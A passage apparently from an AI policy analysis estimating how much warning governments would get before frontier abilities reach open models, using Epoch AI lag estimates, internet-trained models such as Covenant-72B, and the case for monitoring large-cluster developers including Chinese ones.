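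The lag of open models indicates roughly how long that warning would be. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many tests, that open models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Its 2024 study found lags of 5 to 22 months on individual tests. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described open models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, so the lag in practical or dangerous abilities could be longer than three months.

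A government would also have more warning if it learned of a model before release. With a 90-day training run and a three-month lag, a government that learned of the run on its first day would have about six months, plus any time the developer spent on testing. That could be enough to repair software that a new model can attack, but hardly enough to pass a law.

Models trained over the internet are years behind conventionally trained ones. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 had come out two years and eight months earlier, in July 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) similarly compares Covenant-72B to an ordinary model of 2023 or 2024. More compute doesn't guarantee even that level of performance. Consilience, an earlier internet-trained model with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2%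 on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

The three-month lag therefore comes mainly from companies with large clusters of their own, many of them Chinese. Monitoring those companies as well as the US leaders could extend the warning well beyond three months, but would need China's cooperation.
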